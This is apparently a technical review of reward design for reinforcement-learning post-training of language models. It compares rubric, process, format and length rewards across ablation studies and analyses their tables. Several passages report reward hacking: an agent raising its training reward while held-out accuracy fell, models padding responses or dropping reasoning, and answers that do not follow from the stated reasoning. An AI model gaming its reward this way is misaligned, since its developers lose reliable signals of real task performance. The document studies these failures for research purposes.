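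Their rubrics come from the model's own work. A lightly trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempted each training problem eight times. If more than three attempts were right, a language model listed the steps they had in common, usually three or four. This produced rubrics for 67% of the 38,870 problems. During training, a judge checked which of the steps each rollout contained, and the reward was

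reward = λ·correctness + (1 − λ)·rubric

where λ sets the balance. The reward isn't conditioned, so a wrong answer still earns credit for good steps. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training reward | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 49.04 | 45.24 | 3.80 |
| Correctness only | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| Correctness and a judge without rubrics | 53.11 | 49.43 | 3.68 |
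| Correctness and rubrics | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |

Removing the rubric and the judge lowered standard accuracy by 1.5 points and strict accuracy by 6.2. A developer who looked only at standard accuracy might reasonably drop the rubric, especially since the judge made each training step about 40% slower.

Correctness-only training also made the mismatch worse, and the rate of mismatches kept rising during the run. Standard accuracy rose by 4.7 points but strict accuracy by only 1.8. About one in eight of the model's right answers didn't follow from its reasoning, compared with about one in 27 for the model trained with rubrics. This is expected when the reward depends only on the final answer, because a rollout whose answer departs from its reasoning still earns full reward if the answer is right.

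A judge without problem-specific steps raised strict accuracy by 2.4 points and slightly lowered standard accuracy, so most of the improvement required the steps. Jia and colleagues also tested giving rubrics to 0%, 20%, 40% or the full 67% of the training problems. Both measures improved with coverage, strict accuracy more steeply, and 20% was already clearly better than none. A consistent trend across four settings is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two runs.

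*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a model that calls on others for parts of a clinical question, with an extra reward term that scores whether it calls the right ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of these calls was 0.105 before training, 0.082 after outcome-only training and 0.455 with the extra term, a change far too large to dismiss. Final answers improved less consistently. The mixed reward beat the outcome-only reward in four of six settings, which is close to what chance would give.

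### Paying for matching calculations

The rubric weights in these experiments depend on a judge model's verdicts. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used rules instead of a judge to reward intermediate steps. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include every calculation. A program compares the numbers in the model's steps with those in the reference solution. The process reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty if the response has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

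Unlike a rubric, this program uses no judge. It recognizes only the calculations in one reference solution, whereas a rubric can accept an unusual solution if its criteria are general enough. The program also can't assess whether the sentences between the calculations make sense.

| Weight of process reward | Weight of outcome reward | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
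| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |

The untrained model scored 33.13%, but it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so some of the gain in every row may come from letting the trained models write out theirs.

In the last row, removing the separate correctness term raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the best mixture and 10 points over correctness alone. But the process reward already contains much of the correctness check, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so a response that matches every step is right. When all five rollouts for a problem end in the wrong answer, which is probably frequent for such a weak model, the process reward still favors the ones that got further along a correct solution.

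The dip at a process weight of 0.1 doesn't fit the trend. Palandye and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the two rewards. Sampling error on 1,319 test questions is about 1.4 points per score, which probably can't explain the whole 4.5-point gap. Differences between training runs could, and would be a simpler explanation than a conflict, since heavier process weights caused no harm.

The process-only model's higher accuracy didn't come with better reasoning, although the paper's abstract says that process-only training improved the validity of the steps. On 45 questions chosen to cover a range of difficulty, checks by GPT-4o and other methods found that only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome-only training, 60% for the mixture with a process weight of 0.9, and 56% for the untrained model. The process-only model also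 averaged about 6.5 more steps than the reference. Its share of matching steps, which it was trained to increase, was the lowest of the four at 0.64. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the gap between 22% and 60% is about 17 solutions. Adding a small outcome weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and may have kept the solutions coherent.

### Rubrics that include the answer

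In some methods the correctness check is part of the rubric. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to write two kinds of criteria for questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Factual criteria concern the final answer and intermediate results, and process criteria concern the steps and logic. A response that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward, even if it fails some process criteria. For any other response, the reward is the weighted share of all criteria, factual and process, that it meets.

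They compared this reward with an automatic check of the final answer, and with a judge that reads a reference answer and then gives one overall score. The table shows averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Answer check | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Judge's overall score | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Rubric, with one rollout revised using it | 45.5 | 55.8 |

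Replacing the answer check with the rubric added 0.7 and 1.4 points. Almost half of the larger gain came from one physics benchmark, where the score rose from 38.3 to 45.8, while scores on three of the others fell. Bi and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints for each method, so differences this small are weak evidence.

Removing the process criteria from the 7B model's rubric lowered the average only from 53.7 to 53.5, so the factual criteria alone were enough for nearly the whole gain. One possible reason is that they check answers better. A program that compares final answers can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, particularly outside mathematics, while a judge can recognize it. The experiment didn't separate this effect from the benefit of partial credit for intermediate results.

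The last row of the table shows a second use of the rubric. If none of the first seven rollouts meets every criterion, the model receives its best attempt with a list of the criteria that attempt failed, and writes a revised version that joins the group as the eighth rollout. This added about 2 points for both models, more than using the rubric as a reward did. When the team removed the process criteria from this step, the average fell from 55.8 to 55.2. Process criteria may be more useful to a model as advice than as a source of reward, though a gap of 0.6 points could be due to chance.

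Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that accepts images, with rubrics in which each criterion has its own method of checking. If a criterion concerns a number, a time or a location in the picture, a language model copies the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge handles only criteria that a program can't check. Some criteria are essential, and a response that fails any of them gets no reward, so the additional criteria affect the reward only when a response meets all the essential ones.

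| Training problems | Correctness only | Rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

These are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 73.5. Correctness alone produced most of the improvement, and the rubric added the rest, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the total. Yu and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores but shouldn't favor either method much. The rubric raised the average on all three sets of problems, which makes the gain more credible than any single row would. Results on individual benchmarks varied more. The rubric raised the score on an object-counting test by 5.9 points after training on ViRL, but lowered the score on DynaMath by 3.6 points after training on DeepVision.

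An audit of the scoring model explains the preference for programs over judges. The scoring model was about as accurate on ordinary responses without the automatic comparison (95.3%) as with it (95.0%). But removing the comparison raised the rate of undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to trick the scoring model, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never stated a final answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to find such weaknesses.

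### When a judge's score helps a correctness check

Developers can also pair the correctness check with a reward model, a network trained on comparisons of responses to give each one a single score. Unlike a rubric judge, it applies no written criteria. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of combining the two on mathematics problems. They started with Qwen3-4B after a short imitation stage and trained it on problems whose answers a program can easily check. They then tested it on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, so GPT-4o compared the responses with the reference answers.

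| Training reward | Average of four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Answer check | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Simply adding the reward model's score to the check did not improve results at any of the three weights. If the team added the raw scores, their different ranges could explain this. The check gives 0 or 1, while the reward model's average score passed 30 in some runs, so even at a weight of 0.1, the reward model might have more influence than the check.

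The successful version limits how much the reward model can change the reward. Rollouts that fail the check get between −0.05 and 0.05, and those that pass get between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on how the reward model ranks them against others with the same result. A wrong answer can therefore never get a higher reward than a right one. But when every rollout fails, the ranking alone determines the update, which is at full strength despite the narrow range.

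Rewarding some wrong answers more than others seems to have helped here, although it looks like the mistake that harmed the search agent. When Tao and colleagues graded only the wrong answers and gave every right one the same reward, the model still scored 61.4 on the easily checked tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math, keeping most of the improvement over the check alone. The results probably differ because the two scores measure different things in answers that fail the check. The search rubric could give full marks to a well-documented wrong answer. In a sample of training groups with both right and wrong answers, the reward model usually ranked the right ones higher, although in about one group in seven it did little better than chance. Its preferences among failed answers may therefore also guide the model towards correct solutions.

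Some of the failed answers may also have been right. On 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, one version of the checking program accepted 68.4% of the right answers and another only 38.6%. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The reward model's score can therefore give credit to correct answers that a strict program rejects, as long as the program's result still limits the harm from wrong answers the model accepts.

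The reward model's score helps more as the check gets worse. When the team trained the same model on problems where the program had failed to confirm the model's answers, the check alone gave 47.4 on the easily checked tests, slightly below the starting score. The reward model alone gave 55.1, and the combination gave 56.8. Removing the reward model's score lowered the result by 9.4 points when training used these problems and by 3.7 when it used the easily checked ones.

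Without the check, however, using the reward model on these problems could make accuracy collapse. In one run, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150. On easily checked problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

The combined method also multiplies a prompt's rewards by a number that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more, but the evidence for this step is weaker. Tao and colleagues report that it added 1.2 points on the easily checked tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. However, a multiplier shared by all of a prompt's rollouts cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Unless the training code skipped that division or applied the multiplier afterwards, the runs with and without the multiplier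 received the same advantages and the gains were chance. The combined method's 12.2-point gain over the correctness check on HardVerify-Math is much larger than the 3.8 points reported for the multiplier. With OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, the combined method lowered the score on this test from 31.6 to 28.4 but raised the score on the other hard-to-check test from 28.9 to 36.7.

The best range for the judge's score also depended on how easy the problems were to check. For easily checked problems, 0.05 on either side worked best, and wider ranges added more noise. When half the training problems were hard to check, ranges of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better. A developer who reuses a weight from another project may therefore give the judge too much influence where the program is reliable, or too little where it often rejects correct answers.

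## What happens when the format term and other auxiliary terms are removed?

A format term can make the final answer readable to the checker, and it can preserve structure that the developer needs for other reasons, such as written-out reasoning or search queries that a search engine can run. If the term only made answers readable, removing it usually does little harm. A checker that reads only boxed answers already gives no correctness reward to an answer outside the box, and a checker that finds answers anywhere doesn't need a box. Removing the term is more likely to harm the structure, because a correct answer normally earns the full correctness reward even if the model wrote no reasoning and ran no search.

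In both jobs, the term has little further effect once the policy has learned the structure. The format reward in *DR Tulu* reached its maximum early in training, and the format-only mathematics runs had nearly stopped improving after about 15 steps. Removing a format term should therefore matter most when it is removed from the start of training.

### A judge that skipped its reasoning

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to judge which of two responses people prefer. In the first turn, the model picks a few criteria and notes possible problems. In the second, it re-examines the responses and gives a verdict. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output that breaks the required format.

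Without the format check, the model learned to skip its reasoning and give only the verdict. The model trained with the check scored highest on all three benchmarks. The reasoning seems to help, since a 14-billion-parameter version built without the second turn scored 3.7 points lower on one of them.

A format penalty ten times as large as the penalty for a wrong verdict can overwhelm correctness early in training. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four right verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed response. Their advantages are +0.51, +0.20 and −2.62 respectively, so the update encourages even the wrong verdicts because they are well formed. Once all eight rollouts are well formed, with four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the format penalty has no effect.

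Jiao and colleagues also tried two other reward designs, and both did worse. One replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a scale from −3 to 3 for how strongly people preferred a response, and the model concentrated on predicting the exact number. The other added a reward for the first turn. Because no reference answer exists for a good choice of criteria, the team had to estimate this reward indirectly, which nearly doubled the computation and gave a noisy signal.

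### When the model can't follow the format yet

A strict format rule can also ruin training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on mathematics with GRPO, using only a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For two of the models, they compared this reward with a version that gives −1 to any response in the wrong format. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy didn't improve, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

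Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm to penalizing a weak model's correct solutions for being in the wrong format. Under the advantage formula, the effect can be severe. In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, one has the right answer outside the box, one has a wrong answer inside it, and six have wrong answers outside it. When only correctness is rewarded, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65. With the format penalty, the wrong answer inside the box gets +2.65, and the right answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers outside the box.

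This explains the Llama collapse better than the Qwen decline, because a model that nearly always uses the box rarely incurs the penalty. The comparison also covers only a harsh penalty, so a small bonus for good format might do no harm. But mathematics training can succeed without any format term. All ten models improved in the main runs, which had no such term, and Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0.

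### Search queries that have to work

In mathematics, a misplaced answer costs the model only its reward. In a search agent, a malformed query never reaches the search engine, so the model has to answer without the information. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested whether a format term helps agents learn to search. Their reward amounts to

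reward = (1 − λ)·correctness + λ·format

with λ at 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), starting from both base models and instruction-tuned ones. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions, in percent.

| Size and algorithm | Base, correctness only | Base, with format | Instruction-tuned, correctness only | Instruction-tuned, with format |
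|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

Leaving out the format term lowered accuracy in eight of the 12 comparisons and raised it in four, so the paper's claim that the term "consistently improves" performance is too strong. Its claim that base models benefit most is better supported, since the term added an average of 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruction-tuned ones. Most of the base-model gain comes from three comparisons with differences of 7 to 9 points, and each score appears to come from a single run. The 7-billion-parameter base model gained 7.0 points with GRPO but only 0.3 with PPO.

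When that model was trained with PPO, a larger format weight λ sped up convergence, but a very small λ had little effect and a very large one lowered final accuracy. If λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the right format earns more than a right answer in the wrong format.

Jin and colleagues then added a retrieval reward, which adds 0.1 when a well-formatted response gives a wrong answer but its search results contain the right one. In four comparisons, all with base models, average accuracy fell in three, by 4.9, 1.5 and 1.0 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the other. Larger retrieval rewards did more harm. They suggest that the correctness term already favors useful searches, and that checking for an exact string may restrict which searches the agent learns to make.

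Giving the bonus only to wrong answers may also matter, because it narrows the gap in reward between an agent that finds the right passage and uses it and one that finds the passage but misreads it. By contrast, the search rubric of Zhang and colleagues, which raised accuracy by about 8 points, rewards evidence only when the answer is right.

### Visible reasoning without better answers

A format term can keep a model writing out its reasoning without making that reasoning useful. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle. In the sequence puzzle, the model gets a table of numbers and has to report the longest series of rows, in their original order, whose values keep rising, along with the number of rows in that series.

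When the reward depended only on the count, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave bare answers. Alam and Rastogi therefore assigned 10% of the reward to a format that includes a reasoning block. Responses then stayed about as long as the untrained model's, but accuracy on both the count and the rows was similar to that of the run without the format reward. Nearly every response contained Python code, up from 35.1% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer.

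Simple features of the table, such as its length and how often the values rise, explained 74% of the variation in the model's counts after training without the bonus and 87% after training with it, compared with almost none for the untrained model. This suggests that both trained models relied on shortcuts, but it isn't proof. Some of the features approximate the right answer, so they would also predict the counts of a model that solved the puzzle properly fairly well.

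The two runs also differed in maximum response length, which was 2,048 tokens without the bonus and 7,680 with it. A response that hits the limit before answering receives no reward, so the lower limit may also have favored short responses. The collapse of reasoning also depended on the task. In the other puzzle, which asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap, training on the count alone improved the answers. When the most common answer from 256 attempts was used, the model identified the right activities in 34% of test cases, up from 0.4%.

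### A reward for an intermediate step

The standard way to solve the scheduling puzzle is to sort the activities by finishing time and then pick each one that fits. Alam and Rastogi tested an auxiliary term that rewards correct sorting. Used alone, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. Combined with equally weighted rewards for the count and the chosen activities, it produced about the same accuracy as a reward for the activities alone, and the model sorted no better on the test set. Removing the sorting term from this mixture therefore seems unlikely to reduce accuracy.

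The timing of the removal mattered more, because removing the sorting reward late did not undo what the policy had already learned from it. The policy trained on the sorting reward alone for the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates, then switched to the count reward. It recovered after 10 updates on the sorting reward but struggled after 20, and after 30 it failed to improve even on the training problems. This is probably because nearly every rollout was wrong by then, which left the correctness term with no spread.

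### Dropping the terms that shape a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on a few processors with a five-term reward. The correctness term, called F1, gives partial credit for word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. A grounding term rewards answers that the retrieved passages support. The other three terms penalize repeated queries, malformed calls and the number of tool calls.

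Verma's book reports that training on F1 alone collapsed where training on several terms survived, and that agents without the behavioral terms made excessive tool calls. Removing four terms together doesn't show which one mattered, though the penalty on tool calls is the obvious candidate for explaining the excessive calls. Verma grades the ablation results as proven, partial or still open, so he considers some of them unsettled.

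Adding up the five terms caused a different problem. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent's training reward rose to about 0.50, but its average accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The grounding measure was about 88%, and the agent was making roughly one query per question, which would keep the penalties for tool calls and repetition low. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as responses grew too long, and collapsed again at step 1,416 with the length limit doubled.

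Verma blames the sum, which pays for good behavior even when the answer is wrong. The revised reward makes the four auxiliary terms conditional on correctness:

reward = F1 + g·(grounding − penalties)

where g is F1 multiplied by the logistic function of F1. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. According to the book, this stopped the reward hacking. One side effect is that wrong answers no longer incur penalties, so an agent that fails after one search gets the same reward as one that fails after 20. The gate could therefore leave some room for excessive tool calls on questions that the agent can't answer.

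### Two terms against four and five

The clearest case against extra terms comes from *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems, using three reward designs with five runs each. The table gives each term's weight and the averages over the five runs.

| Design | Correctness | Format | Length | Repetition | Step markers | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
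|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms | 0.8 | 0.2 | none | none | none | 48.4 | 287 |
| Four terms | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | none | 22.8 | 412 |
| Five terms | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 29.9 | 385 |

The length term gives a higher reward to longer responses, up to 500 tokens, whether or not the answer is correct. Three of the five runs that used four reward terms collapsed, and Pradipta reports that the policy had learned to write long responses without content. The repetition term, which rewards a higher share of unique three-word sequences, was supposed to prevent this.

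The formulas in the thesis show that the repetition term was too weak for that job. If two answers are wrong but have the right tags, a 100-token response without any repetition earns 0.018, while a 500-token response that is almost entirely repetition earns about 0.04. When every rollout in a group is wrong, GRPO scales such small differences up to full-sized advantages, so the policy can learn to pad its responses.

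The comparison gives only limited support to Pradipta's conclusion that less is more in reward design. The five-term design did better than the four-term one. If the three collapsed runs scored close to zero, the other two four-term runs must have averaged about 57%, higher than the two-term design. The four-term design may therefore do harm by making training unstable, not by worsening learning when training succeeds. It also differs from the two-term design in several ways, adding length and repetition terms and cutting the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05. The designs isolate only the step-marker term, which the four-term design drops, giving its weight to correctness. Every design also gave zero reward to a malformed response, so the experiment never removed format from the reward.

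The 48.4% is also low for this model. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B before any training and 74.4% after training with correctness alone. They used different prompts and about 8,000 training problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the thesis reports that its four-term design barely improved on the untrained model, so the untrained model scored below 22.8% under the thesis's own prompt and tags. Much of the rise to 48.4% may therefore have come from learning to present answers the model could already find.

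The training setup may have made every design fragile. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was 50 times the one Alam and Rastogi used. Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all responses from the five-term models contained step markers such as "First", and about half of the responses with such markers were correct, yet overall accuracy was 29.9%.

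### Starting ability, task length and conflict

One way to compare these designs is by how they rank a correct answer in the wrong format against an incorrect answer in the required format.

| Design | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence puzzle with format bonus | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Search agent (7B) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
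| Groningen thesis, two terms | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mathematics with format penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two-turn judge | 0 | −100 | −10 | −100 |

The last three designs all score a wrong answer in the right format above a malformed response. This doesn't always cause collapse, since the two-turn judge trained well under the harshest version. Starting ability probably explains the difference. The judge started from models that could follow instructions and probably produced few malformed responses, whereas the Llama base model produced many.

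A gentler reward isn't always enough, because a format term can only reinforce a format that the model sometimes produces. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for reasoning under the same conditions as the Qwen base model. It had trouble following the search format and was slow to start searching. It reached 34.4% with PPO and 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 43.4% and 42.0% for the Qwen model.

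Task length may also matter, because an agent that needs several searches has more chances to break the format. For the 3-billion-parameter base models, the format term added about 2 points on single-fact questions and 11 to 13 points on questions that need several facts. But in the 7-billion-parameter GRPO run, the gains were 6 and 7 points, so task length can explain only part of the benefit. Models don't always need the correct format to use tools. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, removing the division by the standard deviation cut the format score to 0% but lowered accuracy by less than a point.

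Conflict between terms explains the remaining cases better than the number of terms. The agent with five summed terms could raise its reward by searching less, and the Groningen models could raise theirs by writing more, without getting more answers right. A format term rarely creates this kind of conflict once the model can follow the format, because putting a correct answer in the right tags takes little extra work.

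## What happens when the length term is removed or reweighted?

Models trained without a length penalty write longer responses. On hard competition problems, removing the penalty can raise accuracy by several points, because the model has room to finish its reasoning. On easier problems, accuracy barely changes. When another reward term already favors long responses, removing the penalty may lower accuracy slightly. Reducing the penalty's weight has less effect than removing it, and sometimes almost none.

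### A limit of 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems with equally weighted rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training cut off every response at 8,000 tokens, but the tests allowed up to 32,000. The table gives results in percent on AIME 2024, the test on which the untrained models exceeded 4,000 tokens most often. GDPO, the team's method, normalizes each reward separately.

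| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, untrained | Over limit, GRPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO nearly eliminated overlong responses and lowered AIME accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On the other four tests, where the untrained models needed fewer tokens, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +5.1 points.

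Training instability may explain part of the smallest model's 6.7-point loss under GRPO. The model's correctness reward fell early as it learned to write short answers. The reward then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 of the 500 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. GDPO used the same two rewards and ended only 0.4 points below the untrained model, so the rewards alone don't explain GRPO's loss.

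These results don't isolate how much the length term lowers accuracy, because they use untrained models as the baseline instead of models trained on correctness alone. Correctness training would probably have raised AIME accuracy, in which case the length term lowered it by more than the table indicates. Even a correctness-only run would have some length penalty outside the reward sum, because a response cut off at 8,000 tokens usually has no final answer and so gets no reward.

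### Why halving the weight did so little

The team then lowered the weight of length alone. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Weight of length | Accuracy, GRPO | Over limit, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

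Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. At 0.25 the model exceeded it clearly more often, but at least 95% of responses still stayed within 4,000 tokens, compared with about 14% before training. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about a point with each reduction. If the weight had no effect, the four scores would fall in that order one time in 24, so a lower weight may have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but each setting appears to be a single run. Averaged over all five tests, GRPO's accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 68.8%, with no consistent trend as the weight fell.

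Liu and colleagues explain that the length reward is so much easier to earn that only a very small weight can offset the difference. The advantage formula suggests how this works. In groups with no right answer, the weight on length cancels, as Wang's λ did. The training code also discarded groups in which every rollout earned the same total. An all-wrong group therefore stayed in training only if some rollouts met the length limit and others exceeded it, and the model could learn only about length from such a group.

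The weight does matter in groups with some right answers, but a moderate reduction may not be enough. Suppose a hard problem gets eight rollouts. Two are right but too long, three are wrong and short, and three are wrong and too long. Under GRPO, their advantages are as follows.

| Weight of length | Right, too long | Wrong, short | Wrong, too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
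| 0.5 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 0.25 | +1.67 | −0.24 | −0.87 |

At equal weights, the update reinforces short wrong answers as strongly as long right ones. It still reinforces short wrong answers slightly at a length weight of 0.5, and discourages them at 0.25. In a group like this one, where no right answer fits the limit, short wrong answers get a positive advantage whenever the length weight exceeds the share of right answers among the overlong rollouts, which is 2/5 here. The rarer right answers are, the lower the weight must be to avoid reinforcing short wrong ones. The weight matters little on easy problems because short answers are usually right.

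Early saturation probably also makes the limit harder to loosen. Once the policy almost always stays under 4,000 tokens, it rarely samples the long solutions that the correctness term could reinforce. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, though the result of the next change to the reward supports part of it.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

In a second sweep, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. A short correct answer earned 1 plus the length weight, a long correct answer earned 1, and any wrong answer earned 0. The results are again for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME.

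| Weight of length | Accuracy, GRPO | Over limit, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

At equal weights, the condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, but the model exceeded the length limit far more often. The drop in correctness early in training was also much smaller. In the hard-problem example above, at any weight, the two long right answers would now get an advantage of +1.73 and all the wrong ones would get −0.58. Groups with no right answers would provide no training signal about length, so the remaining pressure to be brief falls on problems that the policy can already solve.

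The length weight also became a more useful control. Each reduction produced more long responses under GRPO, while nearly all of the change under GDPO came when the weight was reduced from 1.0 to 0.75.

Accuracy under GRPO improved with the looser limit only when the runs had both the condition and a lower weight. At the three lower weights, the conditioned runs averaged 70.0% to 70.6% over the five tests, against 67.8% to 68.8% for the unconditioned ones. At equal weights, the average was 68.3% with or without the condition, so the paper's claim that GRPO produced no meaningful gains in accuracy from the looser limit holds only there.

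The team also used a conditioned length reward for programming tasks, alongside a reward for the share of tests passed. Under GRPO, adding a third reward for code that runs without errors raised the share of overlong responses on three of four benchmarks, from 5.2% to 11.2% on one, and lowered it slightly on the fourth. Pass rates changed by at most 2.4 points. Adding a term reduces the length term's share of the total reward, so it can loosen a length limit even if the length weight stays the same. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from single runs and one benchmark moved in the opposite direction.

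A similar problem arises when the main reward measures quality rather than correctness. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that proposes search queries, points out that a response may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A plain length penalty rewards both. Under a fixed penalty, the model went through a phase of predicting queries with little visible reasoning. Continued pressure to be brief then removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. Rewarding an exact length instead lets the model fill the budget with repetition. The report therefore recommends penalizing only excess length and giving no credit for brevity unless the query is good.

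### Training with no length term

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) include a run with no length term, which the 4,000-token experiments lacked. They trained models on mathematics for 800 steps with GRPO and several kinds of length control.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
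| Correctness only | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty relative to the group, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty relative to the group, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Correctness multiplied by a length factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

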